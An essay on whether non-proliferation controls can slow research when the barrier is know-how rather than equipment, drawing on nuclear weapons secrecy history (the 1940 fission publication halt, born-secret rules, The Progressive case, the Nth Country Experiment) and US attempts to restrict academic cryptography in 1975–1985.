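# Can non-proliferation controls slow research when the barrier is know-how rather than equipment?

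## What know-how is and how governments try to control it

Non-proliferation controls are the treaties, laws and licensing rules that governments use to try to keep dangerous technology from spreading to other states or to terrorists. Most of them apply to physical goods. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, customs officers can open a crate of missile parts, and a licensing office can refuse a shipment of advanced chips. Know-how is the ideas and skills needed to make something work. People carry it in their heads, so it can spread without a shipment to inspect or seize. Governments have faced this problem in nuclear weapons design, cryptography and biology, and they now face it in artificial intelligence, where some of the progress comes from better methods and some from more computing power.

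Export-control officials class know-how as "intangible technology". Stewart (2016), in *Examining intangible controls*, a study for King's College London, concluded that controls on intangible technology are imperfect but play an important part in non-proliferation, and that export law at the time was poorly suited to the task. Much of the difficulty comes from treating know-how as one thing, when it has at least two parts that spread in quite different ways.

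### Three barriers

Work can be held up by a lack of equipment and materials, tacit skill, or an idea. Even a good cook cannot bake bread without an oven. A child who has read a full account of how to ride a bicycle will still fall off for lack of tacit skill. Someone who has the dexterity to open a combination lock but doesn't know the number is missing only an idea, which a frican supply over the telephone. When a missing idea holds up a whole field, the field has a conceptual bottleneck. Once somebody finds the idea, anyone can write it down and copy it.

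Stewart's model of how a country or firm acquires a capability has much the same parts. A maker must bring together equipment, materials and information, both explicit and tacit, and must usually repeat the process many times before the product works. The model mainly describes someone catching up, so the information already exists somewhere. But a conceptual bottleneck can hold up everyone, including the leader, because nobody has had the idea yet. A government can be good at guarding a leader's secret but hopeless at restraining research that might produce a new idea, or vice versa.

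Producers tend to face several barriers at once. Stewart describes Chinese producers of carbon fibre who bought equipment abroad, took over foreign firms and hired outside experts. As of 2016 they could still make only small batches of anything beyond the most common industrial grades. Industry specialists told him that the difficulty was in combining the ingredients, and that producers could not buy their way past it. This makes it hard to attribute a delay to one particular control, since the cause might have been another ingredient that the producer had not mastered.

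### How skill spreads and how ideas spread

Codified knowledge is set down in papers, designs or code that others can use without meeting the author. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice or from other people that written instructions do not fully convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the concept of tacit knowledge, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The distinction owes much to the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), whose *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* locates tacit knowledge in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) adopts their definitions and adds that people therefore pass on tacit knowledge best in person.

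Dennis gives an example from peaceful physics in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Other laboratories could read all of them, but often failed to build a working machine until they hired one of Lawrence's students. Stewart notes that even a person who has mastered one application will generally need more trial and error to master a related one.

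Dennis judges that a shortage of skill probably will not stop a weapons programme, but that it makes early failures more frequent, raises the cost and causes delays. The record of biological weapons programmes is consistent with this. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that skill can also die out. If the people who have it stop working and train no successors, a later generation must partly reinvent what they knew.

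The economist Paul Romer divided economic goods into objects and ideas. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) describes ideas as instructions or recipes, such as the recipe for turning sand into computer chips. He calls ideas "nonrivalrous" because, unlike with objects, one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Jefferson had already seen why ideas are hard to control. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, a letter of August 1813, he wrote of an idea that "the moment it is divulged, it forces itself into the possession of every one", and that the receiver cannot get rid of it.

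A government can confiscate a machine and can sometimes stop a course of training partway through, but it cannot recall a published idea. A control on ideas therefore has to work before publication, and one lapse may undo it, while a control on skill can let a good deal through and still cause delay. Montiel (2025), in *Intangible Threats*, partly overlooks this difference. He argues that a single transfer of knowledge is enough because the recipient can keep it, use it and pass it on. This is true of a blueprint, but he also includes training and consulting, where a single transfer may take someone several years.

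Publishing knowledge does not give everyone the ability to use it. In every case Stewart examined, producing an item of concern took more than codified knowledge. Even in 3D printing, where the design can be sent as a file, an operator has to set the machine for the alloy and for how that individual machine performs. But most of his examples are manufactured objects. When the product is itself a text, such as a proof or a computer program, the file may be nearly everything someone needs.

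Equipment can also replace skill over time. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first depended in each laboratory on one technician with "golden hands". The method has since been standardised, and laboratories now buy a machine and train staff to run it. Manufacturers have strong commercial reasons to remove the scarcity of skill that some controls rely on.

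### Independent rediscovery

Secrecy keeps an idea from others only until they find it themselves. Its value therefore depends largely on how often a second group reaches the same result without access to the first group's work, which is called independent rediscovery.

Independent discovery is less common in ordinary research than the famous examples suggest. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure it. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that another group beat the researcher to the result in about 2.5 per cent of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in a common archive, the figure for 1999 to 2017 was 2.9 per cent. Disputes over who invented first involved only about 0.02 per cent of US patent applications.

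These rates allow a rough forecast. If the probability that someone else publishes the idea in any year is p, the chance that nobody has done so after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2 to 3 per cent a year, the idea has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of still being unpublished after twenty years. Clancy supposes, without having measured it, that an important idea might face a 10 per cent chance each year, which would lower that figure to 12 per cent. By the same formula, it becomes more likely than not that someone else will have published the ordinary idea after some 23 to 34 years, and the important one in under seven.

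The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which nobody has shown. Direct evidence is scarce because researchers stop looking for a result once they learn it has been published. There is better evidence that important results attract more searchers. In the protein data, structures solved by more than one team drew 26 citations over the next five years, against 17 for the others. Governments seldom want to hide ordinary results, so the higher rate is probably the relevant one for them, and a determined rival programme may exceed even that. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Secrecy might protect such ideas for decades, but a censor would have as much trouble as anyone else recognising them in advance.

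### What a control can act on

Dual-use research produces results that serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The same laboratory, and often the same paper, serves medicine or commerce as well as weapons, so a control that slows the harmful use will usually slow the peaceful one too. A government can forbid outsiders a purely military technology and lose little, but a ban on dual-use research would lose the peaceful benefits as well. Governments have therefore tried five narrower kinds of control, on publication, people, products, funding and declared purpose.

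Publication controls apply most directly when the barrier is a missing idea. An official can classify a result, order its author to keep silent, or ask a journal to leave out a passage, but must do so before release. Export rules generally exempt information already in the public domain because further copying is so hard to stop. Stewart would remove that exemption for printed material specific to weapons of mass destruction, though he accepts that restricting open dissemination raises questions of free speech.

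Controls on people suit tacit skill because it moves with the people who have it. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign postgraduates to get a certificate before they apply for a visa, and by 2016 its list of research subjects ranged from microbiology to artificial intelligence. The United States goes further with its "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. However, screening can focus on the wrong people. Carrigan found that states with successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home, while Western governments worried mainly about weapons experts who might emigrate.

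Product controls cover knowledge only when it relates to a listed item. The export control regimes, which are groups of supplier states that agree common lists of sensitive goods, define controlled technology as specific information "necessary for the development, production or use" of goods or software. Stewart noted with surprise that the regimes' lists did not expressly cover design information for nuclear weapons. But a product control can restrict know-how that a maker has built into a device or program, whether or not the buyer understands it.

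A government that pays for research can attach conditions to the money, withhold it from a line of work, or pay people to do something else. After the Soviet collapse, the United States gave grants to senior Russian weapons scientists so they would not be tempted to sell their expertise. Carrigan reports that the feared exodus to hostile states never happened, but the re-employment programmes had also made slow progress, so it is hard to say how much the grants contributed. Conditions on public money also do not bind a laboratory that can get funding elsewhere.

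Declared purpose is the most flexible of the five. Under "catch-all" rules, suppliers need permission even for unlisted help if they know, or officials have told them, that it will contribute to a weapons of mass destruction programme. Purpose can also free work from control. The regimes exempt basic scientific research, which the European Union's list describes as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Stewart found that people applied this exemption inconsistently and proposed tying it to technology readiness levels, a scale NASA devised in the 1970s that runs from observing basic principles (level 1) to a system proven in operation (level 9). The exemption would end at about level 4 or 5, where researchers begin to validate components in the laboratory or in realistic conditions.

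He expected purists to object that weapons programmes could then draw freely on outside researchers for concept development. That may be a tolerable loss in most engineering, where much difficult work remains after the concept. When the concept itself is the bottleneck, the loss almost defeats the rule, because the decisive step happens at the bottom of the scale, in work the rule does not restrict.

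### What "slowing progress" can mean

A control may delay the date when a second country, company or group gets a technology to work. It may limit how many others ever succeed. Or it may delay widespread use, so that ordinary people get the technology some years later, even though specialists already understand it well.

A control can affect one of these outcomes differently from another. A rich rival with good scientists may rediscover a secret idea almost as soon as it would have read about it, while poorer states never follow because they lack the skill or the materials. Secrecy would then have done little to delay the first success, and the small number of successes would not prove that secrecy worked. A rule on products might not delay discovery anywhere, yet still keep a method out of common equipment for a decade. A verdict on nuclear secrecy, the cryptography rules, the limits on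 biology or the newer controls on AI therefore needs a separate answer for each of these outcomes.

Judging whether a control slowed research means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the control, which nobody can observe. Historians can look for rivals who faced no restriction, or for dates when a restriction began or lapsed, but even then a scarce material or a lack of interest may explain the delay just as well. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Dennis values the time a weapons programme spends acquiring skill because it gives analysts and policymakers time to think and act, but that time is of little use to a government that has not noticed the programme.

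## Nuclear weapons design: secret ideas, scarce material

Physicists restricted nuclear knowledge before any government asked them to. In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee there, had feared for years that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their fission results privately rather than publish them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, dismissed the idea with "Nuts!", according to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret*.

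### The publication halt of 1940

Szilard's first attempt nearly succeeded. By early April 1939 leading British physicists and a second American group had promised to cooperate, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to go along with the majority. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not join. They doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke it. They had also probably seen an American news release which wrongly implied that the key result was already public. Their next paper, published on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within weeks scientists in Britain and Germany were writing to their governments about it.

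In March 1939, Columbia and Paris independently found, at almost the same time, that fission releases neutrons. Clancy's figure of 2 or 3 per cent a year for ordinary research is a poor guide to a race like this one, where the few laboratories able to do the experiment all knew why it mattered.

The second attempt came after war broke out in Europe. Szilard withheld a paper in February 1940. That spring Fermi and a student measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would show whether carbon could be used in a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. In June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, formalized the arrangement. He wrote to journal editors proposing that authors send fission papers to a committee, which would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest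 to a few researchers. To protect the authors' claim to priority, he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The government took no part, as an admiral had told the scientists in April to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

By then German troops were overrunning France, and people who would have refused six months earlier agreed. Even so, that June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Berkeley describing the first step towards making plutonium. The researchers hadn't connected their work with fission.

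The halt may have mattered most in Germany. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the American secrecy rules, likewise thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently. But the programme had other troubles. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, described the German physicists as divided, and recalled that Werner Heisenberg asked the armaments minister for only a very small sum in 1942. Withholding the figure denied the Germans a chance to correct their mistake, but their programme might well have failed anyway.

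The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, who noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one. A 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books recounts this but says it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Moscow already had much better evidence, a British report that a bomb was feasible, which a spy had passed on in October 1941. Soviet officials did nothing with it for months, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after receiving further intelligence about German work. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, attributes the decision both to prodding by his scientists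 and to espionage. Flerov's letter was probably a minor cause, but his inference was sound, and any expert who reads a field closely could draw the same one when its leading authors suddenly stop publishing.

### Information that is born secret

After the war Congress replaced these voluntary and military controls with a statute. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information", but legislators found the line between the two too hard to draw. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of a history by Alex Wellerstein, gives some of the credit for the stricter law to General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while a congressional committee was still working on the bill.

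The final Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), and on using that material to generate power. Because the definition included fuel production and civilian power, a good deal of ordinary engineering fell under the same rule as weapons. A replacement Act in 1954 added weapons design by name.

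Most government information becomes secret when an official decides that it should be. But if information fits the definition of Restricted Data, the law restricts it from the moment somebody thinks of it, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". It stays restricted unless officials release it. According to Quist, the reasoning was that a new discovery in this field might be so important to national security that it had to be controlled immediately.

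The definition also covers private work, because it depends on what the information is about, not on who produced it or paid for it. A physicist with no government contract, working at home, can lawfully produce Restricted Data but cannot pass it to anyone without clearance. Quist writes that she might not be allowed to keep her own notes. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, later wanted a similar law for cryptography. Some people have since proposed born secret as a model for restricting AI research.

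For three decades the government enforced the rule on private parties mainly by asking. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which administered the Act, objected to a *Scientific American* article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and they did. Since nobody refused, no court had to decide whether the government could have forced them to comply.

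### United States v. The Progressive

The born-secret rule was tested in 1979, when Howard Morland, a journalist and activist with little training in physics and no security clearance, wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly. Wilson describes how Morland worked from interviews with weapons scientists and from encyclopedia articles, one of them by Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the American design. His editors argued that readers needed the information to understand the debate over nuclear weapons. The government replied that the article contained Restricted Data and would help others build the bomb. Under the rule, the article could be secret even if all of Morland's sources were open, as he said they were.

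According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin temporarily barred publication on 9 March, then replaced that order with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. American courts very rarely grant such prior restraints, which are government orders that block publication rather than punish it afterwards. Warren acknowledged that a mistake against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", but he thought that a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

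He weighs the worst outcome on each side but says little about how likely either was. A hydrogen bomb depends on a fission bomb, so a state that wanted to use the article would first have needed a working fission bomb and the fissile material to make one. The injunction could at most have protected the last stage of a long programme.

The secrecy soon became hard to manage. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, the government classified his reply and the defendants could not read it. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources for the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, set out the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that too, and several more threatened to.

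The government dropped the case, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) adds that the lawsuit had in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses. Until the government sued, a foreign reader could not have distinguished his drawings from any other enthusiast's.

No higher court has ruled on whether the government may suppress what a private citizen works out from public sources. The First Amendment Encyclopedia treats Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, which seems to overstate the weight of a trial judge's preliminary order that an appeals court set aside. According to Quist, this is the only case in which the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party who would not comply. The born-secret rule therefore remains in force, and nobody knows whether it would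 survive a determined challenge.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Fifteen years before the case, the government had started to test how much of the bomb's design was still secret. By the early 1960s officials worried that an unspecified "Nth country" might follow France in acquiring nuclear weapons. The laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two main American centres of weapons design, wanted to know whether such a country could design a bomb from published material alone.

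In the spring of 1964 it gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them was a weapons designer. They could use the open literature, computers and unclassified technical help to design a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that gets government records declassified, has published the surviving documents, which show how hard the managers tried to prevent accidental hints. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track. They also needed security clearances from the start, because anything they worked out would be classified from the moment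 they produced it.

The managers had expected the work to take a year. It took three, though the team worked part-time and put in only about three person-years. In April 1967 the team submitted a design for a hypothetical test. They believed the design was credible without a real explosion, and the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible weapon.

It is harder to say whether the design would have worked, because government reviewers have blacked out nearly all the evidence. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that the surviving parts of the internal critique are unflattering. The critics ran their own calculations, using computer programs the team had never seen, and got different figures. They also thought the team's confidence in the yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein concluded that there was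 no evidence of success and that citing the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design was close to misleading.

The later release weakens that conclusion somewhat. In the newly published briefing, James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, stated as an unclassified fact that the experiment had succeeded. A State Department notice also called the design "workable". Dobson had already recalled Frank privately telling the team that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". But the notice presumably repeated what Livermore had told the department, so this evidence is still the laboratory's assessment of its own experiment. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates.

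The experiment ended with a design on paper, and nobody produced fissile material, made a component or assembled a device. The report assumed that the Nth country already had factories, workshops and laboratories, and estimated that plants for making plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus another $10 million a year to run. An appendix called plutonium production "the major expense". The team also had two advantages over the wartime designers at Los Alamos. They could read two decades of published physics and engineering, and they knew that a bomb could be built, which no secrecy rule could have hidden after August 1945.

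### The skill that paper leaves out

MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 article on tacit knowledge looks at first like a rebuttal. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories and compared their accounts with the history of each national programme. Los Alamos is their best example of clever people badly misjudging the practical work. The physicist Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller not to bother joining, because once the plutonium was available the rest would be easy. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. In less than three years, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it was for engineering that the physicists had taken for granted.

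The voluntary halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years offers some evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that skill fades without practice. MacKenzie's interviewees recalled that designers came to trust their computer models more and more during the halt, especially as older colleagues left. When testing resumed, one result showed that they had badly underestimated how weapons change with age. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of the research, puts the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen, and falling. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the craft might vanish after a gap of about two generations. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this loss as only one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, institutions and expertise.

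The attempts to copy the American bomb are less convincing evidence. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description in June 1945, yet the Soviet Union needed another four years to test its version. Mackenzie and Spinardi take this as a sign that the description was not enough. They are partly right, and the Soviet designers also spent time checking everything because they could not be sure Fuchs was reliable. But for most of those four years the designers had no plutonium to put in a bomb. The Soviet production reactor started up in June 1948, and the test took place fourteen months later, on 29 August 1949. The designers acquired most of whatever skill they lacked while they waited for material.

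Britain is better evidence, because several of its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Britain's own project still took longer and produced a noticeably different design.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The Nth Country physicists had no contact with weapons designers, so their result suggests that outsiders could solve the written part of the problem by 1967. It provides almost no evidence about workshop skill, which is where MacKenzie and Spinardi see the difficulty. Frank himself told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring understanding was much harder. The two accounts do overlap on judgement. Wellerstein suspects that the hardest part of designing a bomb is knowing whether it will work, and American designers gained confidence in their judgement from many test explosions. A state content with a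 crude and unreliable weapon might need much less confidence.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they can't rule out a simpler route, and that a new programme would benefit from knowing the task is possible and could borrow skills from civil nuclear power or conventional weapons. They compare the need for skill to friction, which slows a programme and perhaps gives others time to detect it. American intelligence followed South Africa's small secret programme in reasonable detail, but South Africa still built weapons.

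### Secrecy or material

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In the mid-1990s MacKenzie counted six states that had exploded a nuclear device and three more that had the ability to do so or once had it.

Secrecy about design can explain only a little of this. The US government published a general account of the bomb project in 1945, and by the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book covered both atomic and hydrogen bombs in detail. New nuclear states did not multiply as this information spread, as they should have if ignorance of design had been holding countries back. Secrecy also did little against the most important rival, the Soviet Union. Soviet spies got around it for the atomic bomb. The hydrogen bomb is a better test of secrecy, because Holloway found no evidence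 of useful leaks and what Fuchs had passed on was misleading. Teller and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam had the central idea in 1951. Soviet physicists reached a similar design on their own and tested it in November 1955.

Scarce material has been a far greater barrier than secret design ideas. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, and by Holloway's figures about half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed, but by the 1991 Gulf War it had not produced enough fissile material for one bomb. Despite their interest in skill, MacKenzie and Spinardi call control over fissile materials the key component of non-proliferation. The National Security Archive also considers access to these materials the most significant barrier, though it agrees that design information deserves protection.

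The barrier lies in processing, because ore proved hard to control. Groves tried to buy up the world's supply and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of known uranium and thorium. Within a year the Soviet Union had found large deposits in its zone of Germany. Turning ore into bomb material takes reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive, hard to hide and possible to inspect. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, had argued soon after the war for controlling materials rather than documents. American policy partly adopted this approach in 1954, when the new Act allowed the government to help other countries build reactors and relied on safeguards, meaning checks that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Quist observes that Congress was implicitly accepting the risk that some of those countries would build bombs.

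Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, but it is still uncertain how much of that is due to these controls. Many states that could have built a bomb may not have wanted one, and a country that never tried provides no evidence that secrecy or safeguards work. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky thought that in the end the only thing that would work was convincing governments that they were safer without nuclear weapons.

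Secrecy and material control overlap. The private research that the Atomic Energy Commission stopped in the 1960s was on centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy made the first formal ruling, under regulations issued in 1998, that privately produced information was Restricted Data. That information concerned a way of separating isotopes with lasers. Both cases were about making fissile material, which is scarce partly because the plants that produce it are large and costly. A published method for making those plants small and cheap would weaken the material barrier, so secrecy about enrichment probably protects more than secrecy about bomb design.

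## Attempts to restrict cryptography research, 1975–1985

Cryptography, the making of codes, requires only a good method and a suitable computer, whereas a state that knows how to design a nuclear weapon still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. In the early 1970s, people outside government therefore mainly lacked the methods. The National Security Agency (NSA) had a near-monopoly on advanced methods in the United States, largely because hardly anyone outside government worked on the subject. When academics took it up, the agency tried to restrict what they published.

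### Public-key cryptography

In older ciphers, the same secret key locks and unlocks a message. The two parties must agree on it beforehand, perhaps by courier, which is impractical for strangers doing business over a computer network. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this. Each person has two related keys, one published and the other kept private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key will open it. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), likened this to a mailbox with two combinations, one for putting letters in and another for taking them out.

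Diffie and Hellman described what such a cipher needed but did not have a complete one. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found one in 1977, now called RSA. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product n with another number, e. To send a message m, written as a number, the sender computes c = mᵉ mod n, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. The receiver recovers m as cᵈ mod n, where d is a private number that is easy to find only if you know p and q. For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, then n is 33, and e and d can be 3 and 7. The message 4 becomes 31, the remainder after dividing 4³ = 64 by 33, and the receiver recovers 4 as the remainder after dividing 31⁷ by 33. Anyone can factor 33, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor a product of two primes that are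 each hundreds of digits long.

One published idea was enough because readers could work out the rest themselves without training at Stanford, as the MIT group did within months. When *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, the inventors offered to post a technical report to anyone who asked, and 7,000 people asked, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in a history for Stanford's magazine. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, told Congress in 1980 that microprocessors could turn almost abstract ideas into machines "overnight". He was exaggerating a little, since public-key methods were slow and large-scale sales of the hardware were still several years away.

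The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material. But according to its internal history, declassified in 2009, the agency regarded their technique as classified, and "now it was out in the open".

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on exporting weapons. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that Meyer was a member of the society and gave only his home address. Journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative, but the researchers could not have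 known that.

Meyer's reading of the rules had some basis. The rules classed cryptographic devices as munitions and required a licence to export unclassified technical data about them. Telling a foreigner about such data counted as an export, even at a symposium inside the United States. Published data was exempt, but a footnote made authors responsible for first getting any approval they needed to publish.

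Hellman was due to present work with two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and, as Hellman remembered it, told him the university would defend him but "we can't go to jail for you". The lawyer also advised against letting the students speak, because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. The students wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families they agreed to stand on the stage while Hellman gave their papers. The government took no action, and the threat kept none of the research from the audience.

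In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas from private researchers. It thought a narrower system of review before publication might be lawful if it had precise rules and procedural safeguards. The government did not publish the opinion, and researchers learned of it only when a House subcommittee released it in 1980. Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA director, told the subcommittee that he disagreed with it.

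The State Department tried to clarify the rules in February 1980. Basic theory would generally need no licence, but the controls covered algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application". This left it largely unclear whether a mathematician working on RSA needed a licence.

### Secrecy orders on inventors

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the agency a firmer legal basis. Patent examiners compared each application with lists of subjects that interested the defence agencies, and referred possible matches to them. If the head of an agency decided disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office had to order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Disobeying the order could mean two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In the 1979 fiscal year the office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 orders, only 43 of them on applications that did not already carry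 security markings.

In April 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders against two private inventions. One was a cipher device that Davida had developed with help from a federal research grant. The other was a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, designed by Carl Nicolai and two partners in Seattle.

Davida first heard of his secrecy order over the telephone, while several students in his office listened. The order required him to name everyone he had sent the material to, but the department's secretary might already have given a technical report containing it to anyone who asked. His chancellor protested, newspapers picked up the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June and Nicolai's in October.

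Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed. He complained that the Nicolai order had helped sell the scrambler, since customers could assume anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be good. A year later, the lawsuit against *The Progressive* lent credibility to Howard Morland's article in the same way.

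After these cases, a board of senior NSA officials had to agree before the agency asked for a secrecy order. By 1980 the agency had only seven in force, and six covered inventions from the 1930s. At least four of those six inventions were by William Friedman, a government cryptologist who was already bound to secrecy. Congress paid him $100,000 in 1956 for the income he had given up. The army filed no patent application for two of his inventions because it thought even a secret one was too risky. Secrecy orders could work for people like Friedman, but Inman pointed out that an academic could avoid one by publishing instead of applying for a patent.

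### Review of research grants

Controlling grants was a way to restrict research before it produced results. In 1975 a researcher who also worked with the NSA told an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that only the NSA could lawfully fund work on cryptography. The official held up new grants in the field while the foundation's lawyers looked for such a law, but they found none. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over this work. When they were told that the foundation had already checked and found no such authority, they said they would have to get a law passed.

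The foundation agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment on their technical quality, but it refused to accept secret reviews, which one of its officials described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

One proposal that the NSA reviewed and approved came from Rivest, who later used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The reviewers were probably the best qualified in the country, but a proposal describes work not yet done, and Rivest himself may not have had the idea for RSA when he wrote it.

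In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman that it would not fund parts of his new proposal, citing an "interagency matter". Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, telephoned the next day to offer NSA money instead. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency might classify his work. Inman told *Science* that he simply wanted to start his own funding programme. According to Wallerstein, however, the agency had concluded that openly publishing the probable results of Adleman's project and a new one of Rivest's would seriously harm national security.

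The foundation gave Adleman his grant in December 1980 on the condition that he let it review any results that might need classification and wait up to sixty days for a decision before publishing. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA, and negotiated different wording. Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the White House eventually decided that both agencies would continue funding the field. The NSA made its first unclassified grant in the 1982 fiscal year. It also persuaded the Office of Naval Research to coordinate cryptography grants with the NSA. Nobody can say how much research this discouraged, because funders often don't have to explain rejections and there is no record of proposals that researchers decided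 not to write.

### The failed bid for a law

Inman asked an internal panel what he could do about academic publication. It gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask for voluntary cooperation. He first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, with its born-secret rule for private research. The agency's history calls the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might affect academic freedom.

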